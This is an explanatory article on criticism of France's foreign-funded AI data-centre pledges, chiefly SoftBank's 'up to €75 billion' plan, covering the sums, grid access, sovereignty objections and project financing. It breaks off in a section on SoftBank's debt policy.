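# Criticism of France's AI strategy and its foreign-funded data-centre pledges

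## What has France been promised, and by whom?

For the past two years the French government has been inviting foreign companies to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in February 2025. On 1 June 2026 he announced €93 billion of foreign investment across all sectors, most of it again for AI. The largest promise came from SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investor, which plans to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in France. Critics doubt that the companies will build everything they have announced, and question how much independence France gains from computers that foreign companies own.

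### Data centres, gigawatts and reactors

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. An AI data centre houses specialised chips, which companies use to train AI models and then run them for customers. Builders usually state its size in units of electrical power, because the grid connection limits how much hardware can run at once. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, and owners replace the chips every few years with ones that do more work per watt, while keeping the same grid connection.

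One gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. French reactors produce 900 to 1,450 MW, and a newer one at Flamanville produces 1,600 MW, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026). Deputy Cyrielle Chatelain wrote the report for a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies.

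By this measure, France is starting from a small base. Chatelain counts 352 data centres in service, of which only eight draw enough power to connect directly to the high-voltage grid. Those eight total 612 MW, while SoftBank's first three sites would average more than 1,000 MW each.

France appeals to developers because it has electricity to spare. Its 57 reactors have a combined capacity of 61.4 GW and can run day and night, as data centres do. Business France, the state agency that promotes investment in the country, puts the low-carbon share of French generation at over 95% in its *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026). France has also exported more than 90 terawatt-hours a year for two years, according to Macron's *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son* (2026). SoftBank's full 5 GW, running at full capacity all year, would use about 44 terawatt-hours, just under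 half of those annual exports.

Cheap power is probably the smaller part of France's appeal. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral AI, told the inquiry that electricity is about a tenth of the cost of producing a model's output. A developer can more easily absorb a somewhat higher power price than wait many years for a grid connection, and much of the French offer concerns that wait.

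### Two rounds of pledges

The first round of pledges came at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-hosted in Paris in February 2025. Macron spoke of €109 billion for AI in the coming years. As Hallam (2025) reported in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, he contrasted French nuclear power with Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" and told the audience that in France it was "plug, baby, plug". The National Assembly inquiry later counted about €95 billion of the €109 billion as money for data centres.

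Two backers pledged most of the 2025 sum. A fund in the United Arab Emirates pledged about €50 billion, according to The Star's *France gets US$108bil in investment pledges* (2026), and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, pledged €20 billion. By the government's count, 11 of the 13 companies that announced data-centre plans in 2025 had secured at least one site a year later.

The second round came at Choose France, the yearly summit where Macron has hosted foreign business leaders since 2018. The ninth edition, at Versailles on 1 June 2026, brought 71 announcements worth €93 billion. The government expects them to create more than 15,600 jobs, across projects that include steelworks and parcel lockers as well as data centres. The summit exists to attract foreign companies, so almost all the money pledged is foreign, and French firms are involved mainly as partners.

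The €93 billion exceeds the total announced at all eight earlier summits. Business France's yearly figures for 2018 to 2025 add up to €87.7 billion across 231 announcements. In his speech, Macron described €87 billion of investment as "confirmed, delivered", but that figure matches the total companies had announced, so it is not a separate measure of what they had built.

### The main backers

Most of the 2026 total is for AI infrastructure. The table follows Business France's list, but Brookfield's row also includes the grid operator's figure for Escaudain's initial capacity.

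| Backer | Country | Sum | Capacity | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Group | Japan | Up to €75bn, with €45bn in a first phase | 5 GW, with 3.1 GW in the first phase | Dunkirk (Loon-Plage), Le Bosquel and Bouchain; later sites elsewhere in France |
| Brookfield, with its subsidiary Data4 | Canada | Up to €30bn, of which €10bn is new | 700 MW at first at Escaudain | Cambrai and Escaudain |
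| MGX, with Bpifrance (Campus AI) | United Arab Emirates, France | About €7.5bn for a second site | Up to 3 GW over all sites | Fouju, under construction; second site still to be chosen |
| Nebius | Netherlands | Over €8bn | 240 MW | Béthune, a former Bridgestone factory |
| Verne and Ardian | United Kingdom, France | Up to €5bn | 500 MW, half of it by 2030 | Paris region |
| Phoenix Group, with DC Max | United Arab Emirates | Up to €4bn | About 500 MW, starting with 18 MW | Lyon region for the first 18 MW |

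Data4 is a French data-centre developer that Brookfield bought in 2023. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, controls the Campus AI venture, in which Bpifrance (the French public investment bank), Mistral AI and the American chip designer Nvidia hold minority stakes. Ardian is a French investment firm, and its partner Verne specialises in low-carbon data centres. Nebius rents out computing power for AI over the internet.

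The sums in the table are hard to compare. SoftBank's plan works out at about €15 billion per gigawatt, Verne and Ardian's at €10 billion, Phoenix's at €8 billion and Nebius's at more than €33 billion. Nebius's figure is probably higher because it sells computing directly and has to buy the chips, whereas some developers provide only the building and its power supply and leave the hardware to their tenants. Differences in construction cost can hardly explain a gap that wide. Adding the rows together mixes spending on buildings and power with spending on chips.

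The pledges are also at different stages. Phoenix has committed a little over €100 million to its first 18 MW near Lyon, and Business France describes the rest of the €4 billion as potential investment.

Companies have also promised France smaller projects alongside the data centres. Salesforce, an American software company, announced a further €2 billion for France, including an AI centre in Paris. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the French computer maker Bull plan to put more than €120 million into AI hardware production. SoftBank and the French electrical-equipment group Schneider Electric intend to make data-centre components at the port of Dunkirk, providing 350 jobs.

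Amazon had announced a €15 billion plan for France earlier in May, according to the start-up news site Maddyness (2026). That plan covers warehouses as well as cloud computing and AI, and it does not seem to be included in the summit's total. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* (2026) lists only €400 million from Amazon, all for logistics.

### Is it €93 billion or €110 billion?

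Two totals circulated in the first week of June. Macron gave €93 billion for all 71 projects, but the Financial Times, in *France's €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron's tech ambitions*, counted more than €110 billion for AI and data centres alone.

The difference arises because Macron's €93 billion includes only the first €45 billion of SoftBank's €75 billion pledge. SoftBank Group (2026) described only the first phase as part of the Choose France summit. Macron likewise told reporters at the Élysée that the government had not counted the money still to come, and that the €45 billion made up nearly half of the total. The confusion is understandable, since Business France printed the full €75 billion in its entry for SoftBank, a few lines below a headline figure that excludes €30 billion of it.

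The arithmetic also supports this. With SoftBank at €75 billion and only the new €10 billion from Brookfield, the six rows of the table add up to nearly €110 billion, well over the total for the entire summit. With SoftBank at €45 billion, they add up to just under €80 billion, which leaves about €13 billion for all the other pledges, from vaccines to tractors. The Financial Times evidently used the higher SoftBank figure, since adding Salesforce's €2 billion to the larger sum gives about €111 billion.

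The newspaper's figure is a fair count of what companies said they might spend. Macron's is narrower, covering only what the government regarded as confirmed, and neither is a count of signed construction contracts.

The Financial Times also put the new capacity at roughly 10 GW, compared with about 1.5 GW installed in France at the end of 2025. The capacities in the table add up to almost exactly 10 GW, but only if Campus AI reaches its maximum of 3 GW. That maximum includes the campus already under construction at Fouju, while the €7.5 billion listed beside it covers only the second site. Dividing €110 billion by 10 GW therefore understates the price per gigawatt.

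Adding the 2025 and 2026 rounds together also risks double counting. Brookfield's €30 billion includes the €20 billion from 2025, though the summit total is only large enough to include the €10 billion increase. It is less clear whether MGX's second site represents new money or an early part of the €50 billion that the Emirati fund promised the year before.

### What the French state puts in

The state's main contributions are land, a place in the queue for electricity, and help with permits. Officials have identified 63 sites with enough space, grid capacity and local acceptance for a data centre. Several are old industrial sites. EDF, the state-owned electricity producer, is providing SoftBank with the site of a former power station at Bouchain, and Brookfield won a government-led selection for a former steelworks at Escaudain.

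Grid access may be worth more to an investor than the land. At the government's request, RTE, which runs the high-voltage network, designed a faster connection procedure for projects above 400 MW on technically favourable sites. RTE aims to connect them within three or four years. The first five sites are Le Bosquel, with an initial 1,000 MW, and Escaudain, Fouju, Dunkirk and Montereau, with 700 MW each. RTE signed the first agreement under this procedure, for Fouju, with the MGX consortium in January 2026.

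Chatelain says the eight large data centres now on the high-voltage grid waited four to five years on average to be connected, so the saving over past practice looks modest. It looks larger if a connection can take eight years, as Sami Slim, who runs the French business of the Japanese operator Telehouse, told the Financial Times.

Parliament also adopted a law on 26 May 2026, six days before the summit, that lets large data centres qualify as "projects of major national interest", a status it created for factories in 2023. The state can itself amend local planning documents to fit such a project and grant planning permission, provided the local authority agrees. The status can also speed up the grid connection and exempt the builder from some rules on protected species.

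A task force from the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, Business France and RTE was helping 56 companies by June 2026, and officials have increasingly given major investors a single point of contact. Macron calls this the "Notre-Dame method", a reference to the Paris cathedral's quick rebuilding after its 2019 fire.

Public capital appears once in the table, as Bpifrance's minority stake in Campus AI. The rest of the state's help is mostly in kind, and much of it comes through companies and agencies that the state owns or directs. This help also contributed to the Emirati fund's interest in 2025, which The Star attributed to "state-sponsored electricity".

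### How Macron won over Masayoshi Son

SoftBank's pledge began in Tokyo, where Macron met Masayoshi Son, the company's founder and chief executive, during a visit to Japan. The visit ran from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Déclaration conjointe du Président de la République française*, 2026). According to Son, Macron asked, "Masa, are you quick?", and Son replied that he was (Rose and Bridge, 2026, for Reuters). By Macron's account, he also told Son that he wanted the deal ready for the summit on 1 June.

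Son was used to hearing such proposals from company bosses. An approach from a head of state intrigued him, and he began to study the idea seriously, according to Berthelot (2026) in *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*. At one stage he floated investing up to $100 billion. He and Macron exchanged text messages while they settled the details, The Next Web reported in *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race*.

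SoftBank published its plan on 30 May, about two months after the visit. Two days later, Son stood beside Macron at the Élysée, where SoftBank and Schneider Electric signed their partnership for Dunkirk.

Personal attention was only part of the attraction for Son, who named nuclear-powered electricity among his reasons for choosing France, according to AFP's *Macron announces 93 bn euros in 'Choose France' investments* (2026). He told Reuters that France already exports electricity as a raw material, and that SoftBank would turn it into something worth more, "so France can export intelligence". At the Élysée, Macron similarly spoke of turning existing energy into artificial intelligence "for the whole world", and in the same sentence he promised that it would help Europe make up its shortage of computing capacity.

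## What did the critics say in June and July 2026?

In the week of the Choose France summit, the Financial Times asked investors, developers and energy executives what might hold the plans back, and most cited delays. Sikander Rashid, who heads AI infrastructure at Brookfield, did not expect the company's site in northern France to receive power before 2029, even though the state has promised it a quicker connection. Telehouse blamed administrative hurdles for a delay of about two years to its €1 billion plan, announced in 2024, to expand from four French sites to eight. Stéphane Raison, who prepares industrial sites for EDF, said developers lose time whenever local authorities and residents oppose a project.

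Most of these people want the data centres built, which makes their doubts harder to dismiss. They said less about money. SoftBank had given few details of how it would pay for its French plan, and several people in the sector told the newspaper that developers often announce large projects years before securing the financing, then build them in phases. This is ordinary practice, so a developer who stops after the first phase has not necessarily broken a promise, but the first announcement is a poor guide to a project's final size.

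The trade press soon repeated these warnings but lost some detail. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reported in the Taiwanese electronics daily Digitimes that SoftBank had pledged €75 billion for three northern data centres. Those sites account for only the first €45 billion.

### Macron's legacy and other people's money

The criticism became more political two weeks later, when Macron hosted the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies at Evian. On the opening day, 15 June, Ania Nussbaum, Benoit Berthelot and Mark Bergen published *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) in Bloomberg. They wrote as much about Macron's political standing as about computing. He had less than a year left in office, his wider effort to revive French industry had in their view largely failed, and AI had become central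 to his economic message. His advisers call the AI effort "Project Marengo", after a battle Napoleon won in 1800 through speed.

The reporters give three reasons for the word "fickle" in the headline. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing start-up, pledged €10 billion in 2025 for a French supercomputing facility and then abandoned the project. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries never went ahead with a planned French investment, despite large public subsidies. It was also unclear whether SoftBank could raise the money for all the AI projects it had promised around the world.

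They also doubted that French policy would outlast Macron, who cannot run again in 2027. Sylvain Bersinger, an economics consultant in Paris, told them that many of Macron's likely successors would want to throw out his legacy. Bersinger was especially unsure about the National Rally (RN), the right-wing party that polls suggest will reach the run-off, because it sometimes favours technology and is sometimes protectionist. Residents were also beginning to object to the data centres over water, electricity, housing and the small number of permanent jobs.

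Macron has argued for years that Europe must not become a "vassal" of the United States, but the new data centres will probably run on American chips and cloud services. The reporters added that French intelligence used software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

The phrase "built on other people's billions" appeared the same day, in the headline of The Next Web's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026). Its author, Ana-Maria Stanciuc, was commenting on the Bloomberg article and credited it, so the two pieces are not independent evidence. Stanciuc mainly sharpened the argument, writing that "the vulnerability is in the verbs" because the companies had committed and planned but had not yet built. Getting from an announced €75 billion to a working 5 GW depends on power connections, planning permission and the changing economics of AI, any of which can delay a project or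 make it smaller.

Stanciuc worries that foreign investors may withdraw their money, but does not discuss what they might control if they stayed. The article also does not discuss digital sovereignty, meaning the ability of France or Europe to run essential digital services without depending on foreign powers.

### A friendlier summer article and a harsher one

The Next Web returned to the subject on 24 July with a more favourable article. It presents Macron and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, as winners in a contest for data centres, and puts its reservations under the heading "The pledge problem". SoftBank pledged "up to" €75 billion, so the figure is a maximum. The article's warning example is Britain, where technology companies had pledged £31 billion alongside Stargate UK, a data-centre project led by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Most of that money had not arrived.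 OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, citing electricity prices about four times those in the United States and unsettled rules on AI and copyright.

The same article says France is better placed than Britain because it has named sites, EDF as an energy partner and construction under way. This may conflate two projects. Construction had started at MGX's site at Fouju, but EDF is SoftBank's partner at Bouchain.

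On 11 August the British magazine UnHerd published a much harsher piece by Harrison Stetler (2026), a freelance journalist in Paris. He assumes that France will build a great many of the data centres and focuses on who will benefit.

Stetler says American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, hold about 70% of the European cloud market. Many of the largest French projects involve American technology companies, either directly or through local partners. Masayoshi Son had spoken of working closely with an unnamed hyperscaler. Stetler therefore argues that unless Europe also develops its own software and AI services, the new computers will mostly serve the companies that already dominate. He quotes Lou Welgryn, president of the French association Data for Good, who fears that a rush to build could "reinforce dependence on actors that dominate the technological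 core". According to Stetler, a French Senate report found that only 1.4 GW of 15 GW in planned data-centre investment comes from Europe.

Stetler concludes that France is left with the "dirty grunt work of the digital economy", supplying land, water and electricity while others keep the profitable parts. He expects a public backlash over water and electricity that Macron's successor will have to deal with.

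### Four claims, often run together

These articles contain at least four separate claims, and readers could easily take them for one. The table shows where each appears.

| Article | Macron does not control the money | The sums are ceilings and conditional | Power, permits or politics may shrink them | Foreign owners and American technology defeat the aim of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, early June | No | Briefly | Main argument | No |
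| Bloomberg, 15 June | Main argument | Yes | Yes, mostly politics | Briefly |
| The Next Web, 15 June | Main argument | Main argument | Yes | No |
| The Next Web, 24 July | Briefly | Main argument | Briefly | No |
| Stetler, 11 August | Briefly | No | Briefly, as a backlash | Main argument |

Hardly anyone disputes that Macron does not control the money, and the government proudly publishes the investors' names and nationalities. People disagree about how much his lack of control matters. Foreign ownership does not in itself make a pledge unreliable, because a private French investor could also announce a maximum sum and stop halfway, and a French president could not force it to finish the data centre.

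Whether the sums are conditional depends on what the companies have signed. Macron's words at the Élysée partly support the critics, because he called only the first 3 GW of SoftBank's planned 5 GW "sûr" and "ferme" (certain and firm). The disagreement is therefore mainly about the first €45 billion, which Macron treated as settled and The Next Web counted as only planned.

The claim about sovereignty is in some tension with the doubts about delivery. If companies build only a fraction of what they pledged, there will be much less foreign-owned capacity to worry about. The question of control is most serious if they build everything, which would prove the doubters wrong about delivery. A critic can still argue that France will get less than it was promised and will not control what it gets, but these claims need separate evidence, such as abandoned projects for the first and American tenants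 for the second.

### What the critics grant

All five articles accept that French electricity is a real advantage. The Next Web called nuclear power the one structural strength in Macron's pitch "that does not depend on a foreign balance sheet". Stetler called energy France's trump card, although he thought the data centres might use up the output of the new reactors Macron has promised. Bloomberg contrasted France with Britain, which has more AI researchers and more offices of American technology companies but more expensive electricity. It also cited the consultancy EY's 2025 figures, which ranked France first in Europe for the number of foreign investment projects, for the seventh year running, and Britain first for the number of jobs such projects created.

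Stanciuc also accepted that Macron can bring powerful people together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was coming to Evian at Macron's invitation. Investors told the Financial Times that direct help from the president's office had sped up their projects. Sami Slim of Telehouse thought Macron's method could be "an incredible lever" if it continued after he left office.

The warmest praise is in the Bloomberg article. Clara Chappaz, France's AI envoy, traced the country's 2018 AI strategy to Macron's "intuition that France had everything", by which she meant mathematicians, carbon-free nuclear power and a growing number of start-ups. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said Macron's AI summit of February 2025 had "fundamentally changed the conversation in Europe". Neither is neutral, since Chappaz represents the government and Lehane's employer sells AI in Europe. Their praise also concerns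 Macron's early interest in AI and his influence on the European debate, not whether SoftBank will build 5 GW.

Stetler makes two concessions on sovereignty. He quotes Giorgos Verdi, of the European branch of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, who sees a case for more computing capacity that is "sovereign and located in Europe" if governments first decide what it is for. Stetler also reports that the French government will replace Palantir's software in its intelligence services with a product from the French start-up ChapsVision. The replacement weakens an example Bloomberg used two months earlier.

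### The same complaints in February 2025

Macron's €109 billion announcement in February 2025 had met many of the same objections within days. Pierre-Louis Bodman, a French politics analyst, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that France lacked the "financial firepower" of the United States and that its budget deficit left little room for public investment in new technology. He saw France's engineers and nuclear power as strengths, but thought the quick rebuilding of Notre-Dame, Macron's favourite comparison, had depended on waiving rules that still held up ordinary projects.

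Critics on the right put more weight on independence. Hélène de Lauzun, in The European Conservative's *Macron Touts Major Investments at Paris AI Summit* (2025), complained that investors had given no guarantees about who would control the infrastructure, data and technology. She quoted Cyrille Dalmont of the Thomas More Institute, a think tank, who contrasted the French plan with Stargate, the American data-centre programme that Donald Trump had announced that January. Dalmont described Stargate as conceived, paid for and carried out by Americans. This overstates the contrast, because Japan's SoftBank and the Emirati firm MGX were among Stargate's first investors, although American companies were to run the project and use the computers.

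During the Paris AI summit, the RN deputy Aurélien Lopez-Liguori told ministers in parliament that Macron was begging ("fait la manche") for €109 billion from Emiratis and Canadians, according to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*. He proposed a sovereign fund to direct French savings into strategic industries, a preference for French and European companies in public purchasing, and exemptions for strategic French firms from European data protection and AI rules. Marc Ferracci, the industry minister, replied that the investment would itself build France's independence.

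Philippe Latombe, a centrist who later chaired the National Assembly inquiry into digital dependencies, welcomed the new data centres just after the summit closed, then asked what data they would hold and who would protect it. Chappaz, then the minister for AI, answered in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* by pointing to SecNumCloud, the French security label for cloud services that handle sensitive data. Her answer replied directly to his question about control over data, but did not address who owns the buildings or the chips.

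### The left's objections

Critics on the left object to foreign money as part of a wider case against the data centres. In *AI Action Summit* (2025), the French digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net described computing power as a prime asset for speculators, and objected that the government was weakening planning and environmental rules to attract them. It also did not accept Mistral AI as proof of French independence, since the company's shareholders include the American investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the founder of the left-wing party La France insoumise, warned in Le Figaro the same month that France was becoming a "digital colony", according to *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a study by students of the École de guerre économique (EGE), a Paris school of business intelligence.

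Left-wing deputies later applied the argument to the Campus AI site at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Arnaud Saint-Martin, of Mélenchon's party, told the Assembly in January 2026 that the project deepened France's dependence under the guise of sovereignty. He pointed to the Emirati funding, the Nvidia chips and the American companies that might rent space there, and said Mistral's part was to make the project look French. The government replied, in the Assemblée nationale's *Centre de données à Fouju*, that keeping data on French soil makes it subject to European law.

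The Green deputy Arnaud Bonnet returned to Fouju in late May, a few days before the Choose France summit, and asked when ministers would stop selling the country to foreign interests. Maud Bregeon, the energy minister, called data centres a major question of digital sovereignty and said it was hypocritical to refuse them at home while using those abroad, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*. Bonnet put the Emirati money at €40 billion, while Saint-Martin had put it at €50 billion. Both treated an announced sum as though MGX had already committed it, and the financial press was criticising the government for doing the same.

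Journalists on the left made the fullest economic case. In *Follow the money*, Lahaye (2026) mapped the owners, builders and suppliers of French data centres for the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that investigates large companies. He concluded that most of the benefit goes abroad, while French construction and electrical firms get a small share. Ophélie Coelho, a researcher at the Paris institute IRIS, told him that "digital sovereignty" was "nothing more than a buzzword" in this context. The Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) introduced the series on 12 June, three days before the Bloomberg article, and predicted that the policy would lock France into a subordinate role in an industry run from the United States.

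This line of criticism grew stronger in the autumn. Hiver (2026), in *«On ne sera jamais 100% indépendants»*, called sovereignty through foreign-run data centres a mirage, and Kloetzli (2026), in *Data centers en France*, called it a smokescreen. The students at the École de guerre économique, who say they are neither for nor against data centres, found the argument about ownership stronger than most others in the debate. In their example, a data centre has foreign capital, an American operator, chips made in Taiwan and American AI models, so only its concrete is sovereign. They recommended that the state distinguish infrastructure that France or Europe really controls from ordinary foreign investment, instead of using one word for both.

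Critics on the left and right made the same complaint but wanted nearly opposite remedies. Lopez-Liguori wanted French money to pay for AI and fewer rules, and his party has supported faster permits for data centres. Saint-Martin wanted the state to plan computing capacity around recognised needs, which would probably mean building much less of it.

### Divisions within the industry

Companies disagree according to what they sell. Foreign-owned operators and investors, such as Telehouse and Brookfield, complain of slow connections and permits, and want the state to do more of what it already does. French companies have more reason to worry about the competition. Antoine Fournier, president of the French operator Thésée DataCenter, told Lahaye that French companies account for less than 10% of the sector's economic weight. His own company has 12 MW, about a twentieth of what the American market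 leader, Digital Realty, runs in France.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral told a Senate hearing that France might deprive its own companies of cheap nuclear power by giving so much of it to foreign operators' data centres, according to a second-hand account on the finance website Dogfinance. The other critics mostly overlook this risk, which remains even if every investor delivers. Mensch has interests on both sides, since Mistral needs the electricity for its own computers but also owns part of Campus AI, which will be one of the largest consumers.

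## What does SoftBank's "up to €75 billion" commit it to?

The first phase of SoftBank's plan makes up nearly half of the €93 billion that Macron announced, so much of the argument about delivery depends on how firmly SoftBank has committed. SoftBank made the pledge in a press release on 30 May 2026, which is worded more loosely than many of the headlines that followed.

SoftBank Group announced a "commitment to develop and operate 5 GW" of capacity in France, representing "an investment of up to €75 billion". Read literally, this commits SoftBank to the capacity but not to a minimum amount of spending. It would meet the commitment by building all 5 GW for €60 billion, but not by spending €75 billion on 4 GW.

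SoftBank's wording becomes less firm as it gives more detail. It describes the first phase as "an initial €45 billion investment to deliver 3.1 GW", without "up to", but later says only that it "plans to deliver" that capacity by 2031. For the remaining €30 billion and 1.9 GW, it "plans to develop additional sites across France" and gives no locations or dates.

The release sets no penalty and names nobody who could hold SoftBank to the plan. A notice at the foot says that the information may go out of date and that actual results may "differ materially" from any forward-looking statements. Listed companies routinely attach such notices, so this one is not a sign of private doubt, and it would not cancel any obligation SoftBank had signed elsewhere.

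Any real obligations would come from agreements on each site, and these had reached different stages:

- **Le Bosquel, 1 GW.** A joint venture between SoftBank, which holds the majority, and the French start-up Sesterce won the right to develop and operate the campus after a local call for proposals. SoftBank Group (2026) promised 400 long-term jobs and a €10 million fund to promote local use of AI, but gave no cost, tenant or lender.
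- **Bouchain, 400 MW.** EDF chose SoftBank as preferred bidder for a construction lease, according to the trade site webhosting.today. The site treats this as a contractual relationship, but a preferred bidder usually still has to negotiate the contract.
- **Dunkirk, size unstated.** In SoftBank's own release, the head of the port and the city's mayor welcomed the project, then mentioned that a competitive tender for a data centre in the Western Harbour was still under way. SoftBank's location, Loon-Plage, is in that harbour, so the company may have announced the site before winning it.

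Le Bosquel and Bouchain together provide 1.4 GW. Unless one of them grows, Dunkirk has to supply the other 1.7 GW of the first phase, more than half of its capacity. Dunkirk seems to have been the least settled of the sites.

### Is the first phase "firm"?

Trade sites soon began to call the first phase firm and the second conditional. *SoftBank in France*, an article on the French AI news site ActuIA, described the €45 billion as "a firm commitment" and said the other €30 billion depended on the successful execution of phase one. It based this on Masayoshi Son's remark to the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche that the total was €75 billion, with €45 billion due by 2031. ActuIA added the condition itself after the quotation, which doesn't mention one.

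The site webhosting.today makes the same claim, but it lists ActuIA among its sources, so it is not independent confirmation. It also says SoftBank used "firm delivery language" for the first phase, overlooking the word "plans", and notes that Fortune had called the €75 billion "aspirational rather than firm".

Spoken remarks give better support for "firm". Macron called the first 3 GW "ferme". Son said on camera at the Élysée that SoftBank would invest at least $52 billion in French data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency. That was about €45 billion, so Son had made the first phase a minimum. Breaking a promise made beside a president would embarrass SoftBank, but France could not sue over it.

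Calling the second phase "conditional" overstates SoftBank's commitment, if anything, because the company has not published any conditions that would release the rest of the money. It could finish all 3.1 GW on time and still decline to build more.

SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, was more careful when he spoke to investors in August, saying that the company had "announced plans" for France, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. He then listed what SoftBank had committed to pay but had not yet paid: $10 billion to OpenAI, $5.4 billion for the robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB, and $3.1 billion for DigitalBridge, an American investor in digital infrastructure. France was not on the list, which suggests that SoftBank did not regard the French plan as the same kind of commitment as a signed purchase. The omission does not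 mean that SoftBank had lost interest in the plan, because the list covered the current financial year and the French spending would run to 2031.

### What €15 billion a gigawatt can buy

The first phase comes to about €14.5 billion per gigawatt and the remainder to €15.8 billion. These figures are close, and SoftBank is unlikely to have priced sites it had not yet named, so it may well have used one rough estimate per gigawatt for both. The table compares them with figures for three other projects, with dollars converted at the late-May exchange rate.

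| Project | Announced sum | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data4, Escaudain | €5bn | 0.7 GW | €7bn |
| SoftBank France, first phase | €45bn | 3.1 GW | €14.5bn |
| SoftBank France, remainder | Up to €30bn | 1.9 GW | €15.8bn |
| Nebius, Béthune | €8bn | 0.24 GW | €33bn |
| SoftBank, Ohio | Up to $500bn (€430bn) | 10 GW | €43bn |

Data4 will build four data centres at Escaudain, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. Its customers normally bring their own servers, while Nebius has to buy its own chips. The Ohio figure, from The Next Web's *SoftBank is investing €75 billion*, is roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, so it must include the computers too.

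Ohio is an imperfect comparison, because the $500 billion is also a ceiling and SoftBank needs new gas-fired power there. Goto told investors that having to build a power plant as well doubles the capital a developer needs, and he called France's spare electricity a unique advantage. But The Next Web puts the cost of gas power for Ohio at about $33 billion, less than 7% of the total. Power plants therefore account for little of the gap between Ohio and France, and computing hardware probably accounts for most of it.

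Goto also said that a new processor from Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls, could save up to $10 billion per gigawatt compared with rival x86 chips. This is a sales claim, and it concerns general-purpose processors, which work alongside the specialised AI chips. Still, if changing one type of chip can save $10 billion, the French budget of about $17 billion per gigawatt can hardly cover a full set of hardware, especially as it also has to pay for the building.

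SoftBank's money would therefore most likely cover buildings, electrical equipment and cooling. Because it amounts to twice Data4's cost per gigawatt, it might also pay for some of the computers. Sesterce's business includes clusters of AI chips, so the joint venture at Le Bosquel may buy some chips itself.

If Nebius and Ohio are a fair guide to the full cost, filling the first phase with working computers would cost roughly €60 billion to €90 billion more, and filling all 5 GW would cost €90 billion to €140 billion more. The tenant would usually pay this and own the chips. These are rough figures from only two projects, one of them small. Even so, €75 billion is probably too little for 5 GW of working AI computers, though many critics asked whether the sum was too large to be believable.

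### How developers pay for data centres

A developer rarely funds a large campus entirely with its own money. It usually sets up a separate company to hold the land, the grid connection and the building, and invests some equity in it. Partners may also buy shares. The developer then looks for a tenant, often a hyperscaler or a large AI company, to sign a long lease. Once the project company has the lease, it can borrow most of the construction cost from banks or bond investors, who expect the rent to repay them.

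These loans are often "non-recourse", which means that if the project fails, lenders can claim its rent and buildings but cannot pursue the developer for any remaining debt. Goto wrote in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, published in July 2026, that SoftBank intends to finance its power plants and data centres this way so that its risk is "in principle" limited to the equity it puts in.

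Suppose, for illustration, that lenders covered 80% of the €45 billion first phase. The project companies would then need €9 billion of equity over about five years. Partners such as Sesterce would provide part of that, so SoftBank would risk less than a fifth of the €45 billion. The buildings in France would cost the same however they were financed, so "investment" is a reasonable word for the total, but it does not mean that SoftBank would supply all the money.

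Son has been fairly open about seeking outside money. According to Stetler, he has spoken of raising capital from various sources besides the unnamed hyperscaler. The remark about Macron building on "other people's billions" would therefore apply almost as well to SoftBank.

This financing method makes the tenant more important than the developer. When a journalist asked about non-recourse loans for another SoftBank business, Goto answered that such financing depends on the credit of the "off-takers", the customers who sign up for the capacity. A bank considering a loan for Le Bosquel would want to know who will pay the rent and for how long.

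SoftBank's American projects show how much a lease matters. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI had signed one by August, and construction of the first building was on schedule. In Ohio, SoftBank was still in the last stage of lease negotiations and hoped to start building before the end of the year. Goto declined to comment when a Bloomberg reporter asked about reports that Nvidia had guaranteed some $250 billion so that OpenAI could rent up to 10 GW there. If the reports were right, the other parties may not have accepted a lease from OpenAI without a richer company's guarantee.

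SoftBank named no tenant for its French data centres in its May announcements, and Goto named none in August. A lease with Amazon, Microsoft or Google would reassure lenders more than one with a young AI company, but it would also strengthen the objection that American firms will control the computing.

Nebius followed the usual practice of announcing first and financing later. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that the company raised a further €250 million for its Béthune site in October 2026. It planned to open the site by the end of that year. So it is ordinary for SoftBank's French sites to lack complete financing a few months after the announcement.

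SoftBank has given a leading role in France to SB Energy, a group company founded in 2019 that built power projects in the United States before moving into data centres. According to Goto, SB Energy had raised about $19 billion for all its projects. The first French phase would need nearly three times as much.

### Can SoftBank afford its share?

SoftBank Group is an investment company, so it pays for new ventures largely by selling its shares in other companies or borrowing against them. It measures its financial safety by its loan-to-value ratio (net debt as a percentage of the value of its holdings). Its policy is to keep this ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in a crisis, and to hold enough cash to repay the bonds due over the next two years.

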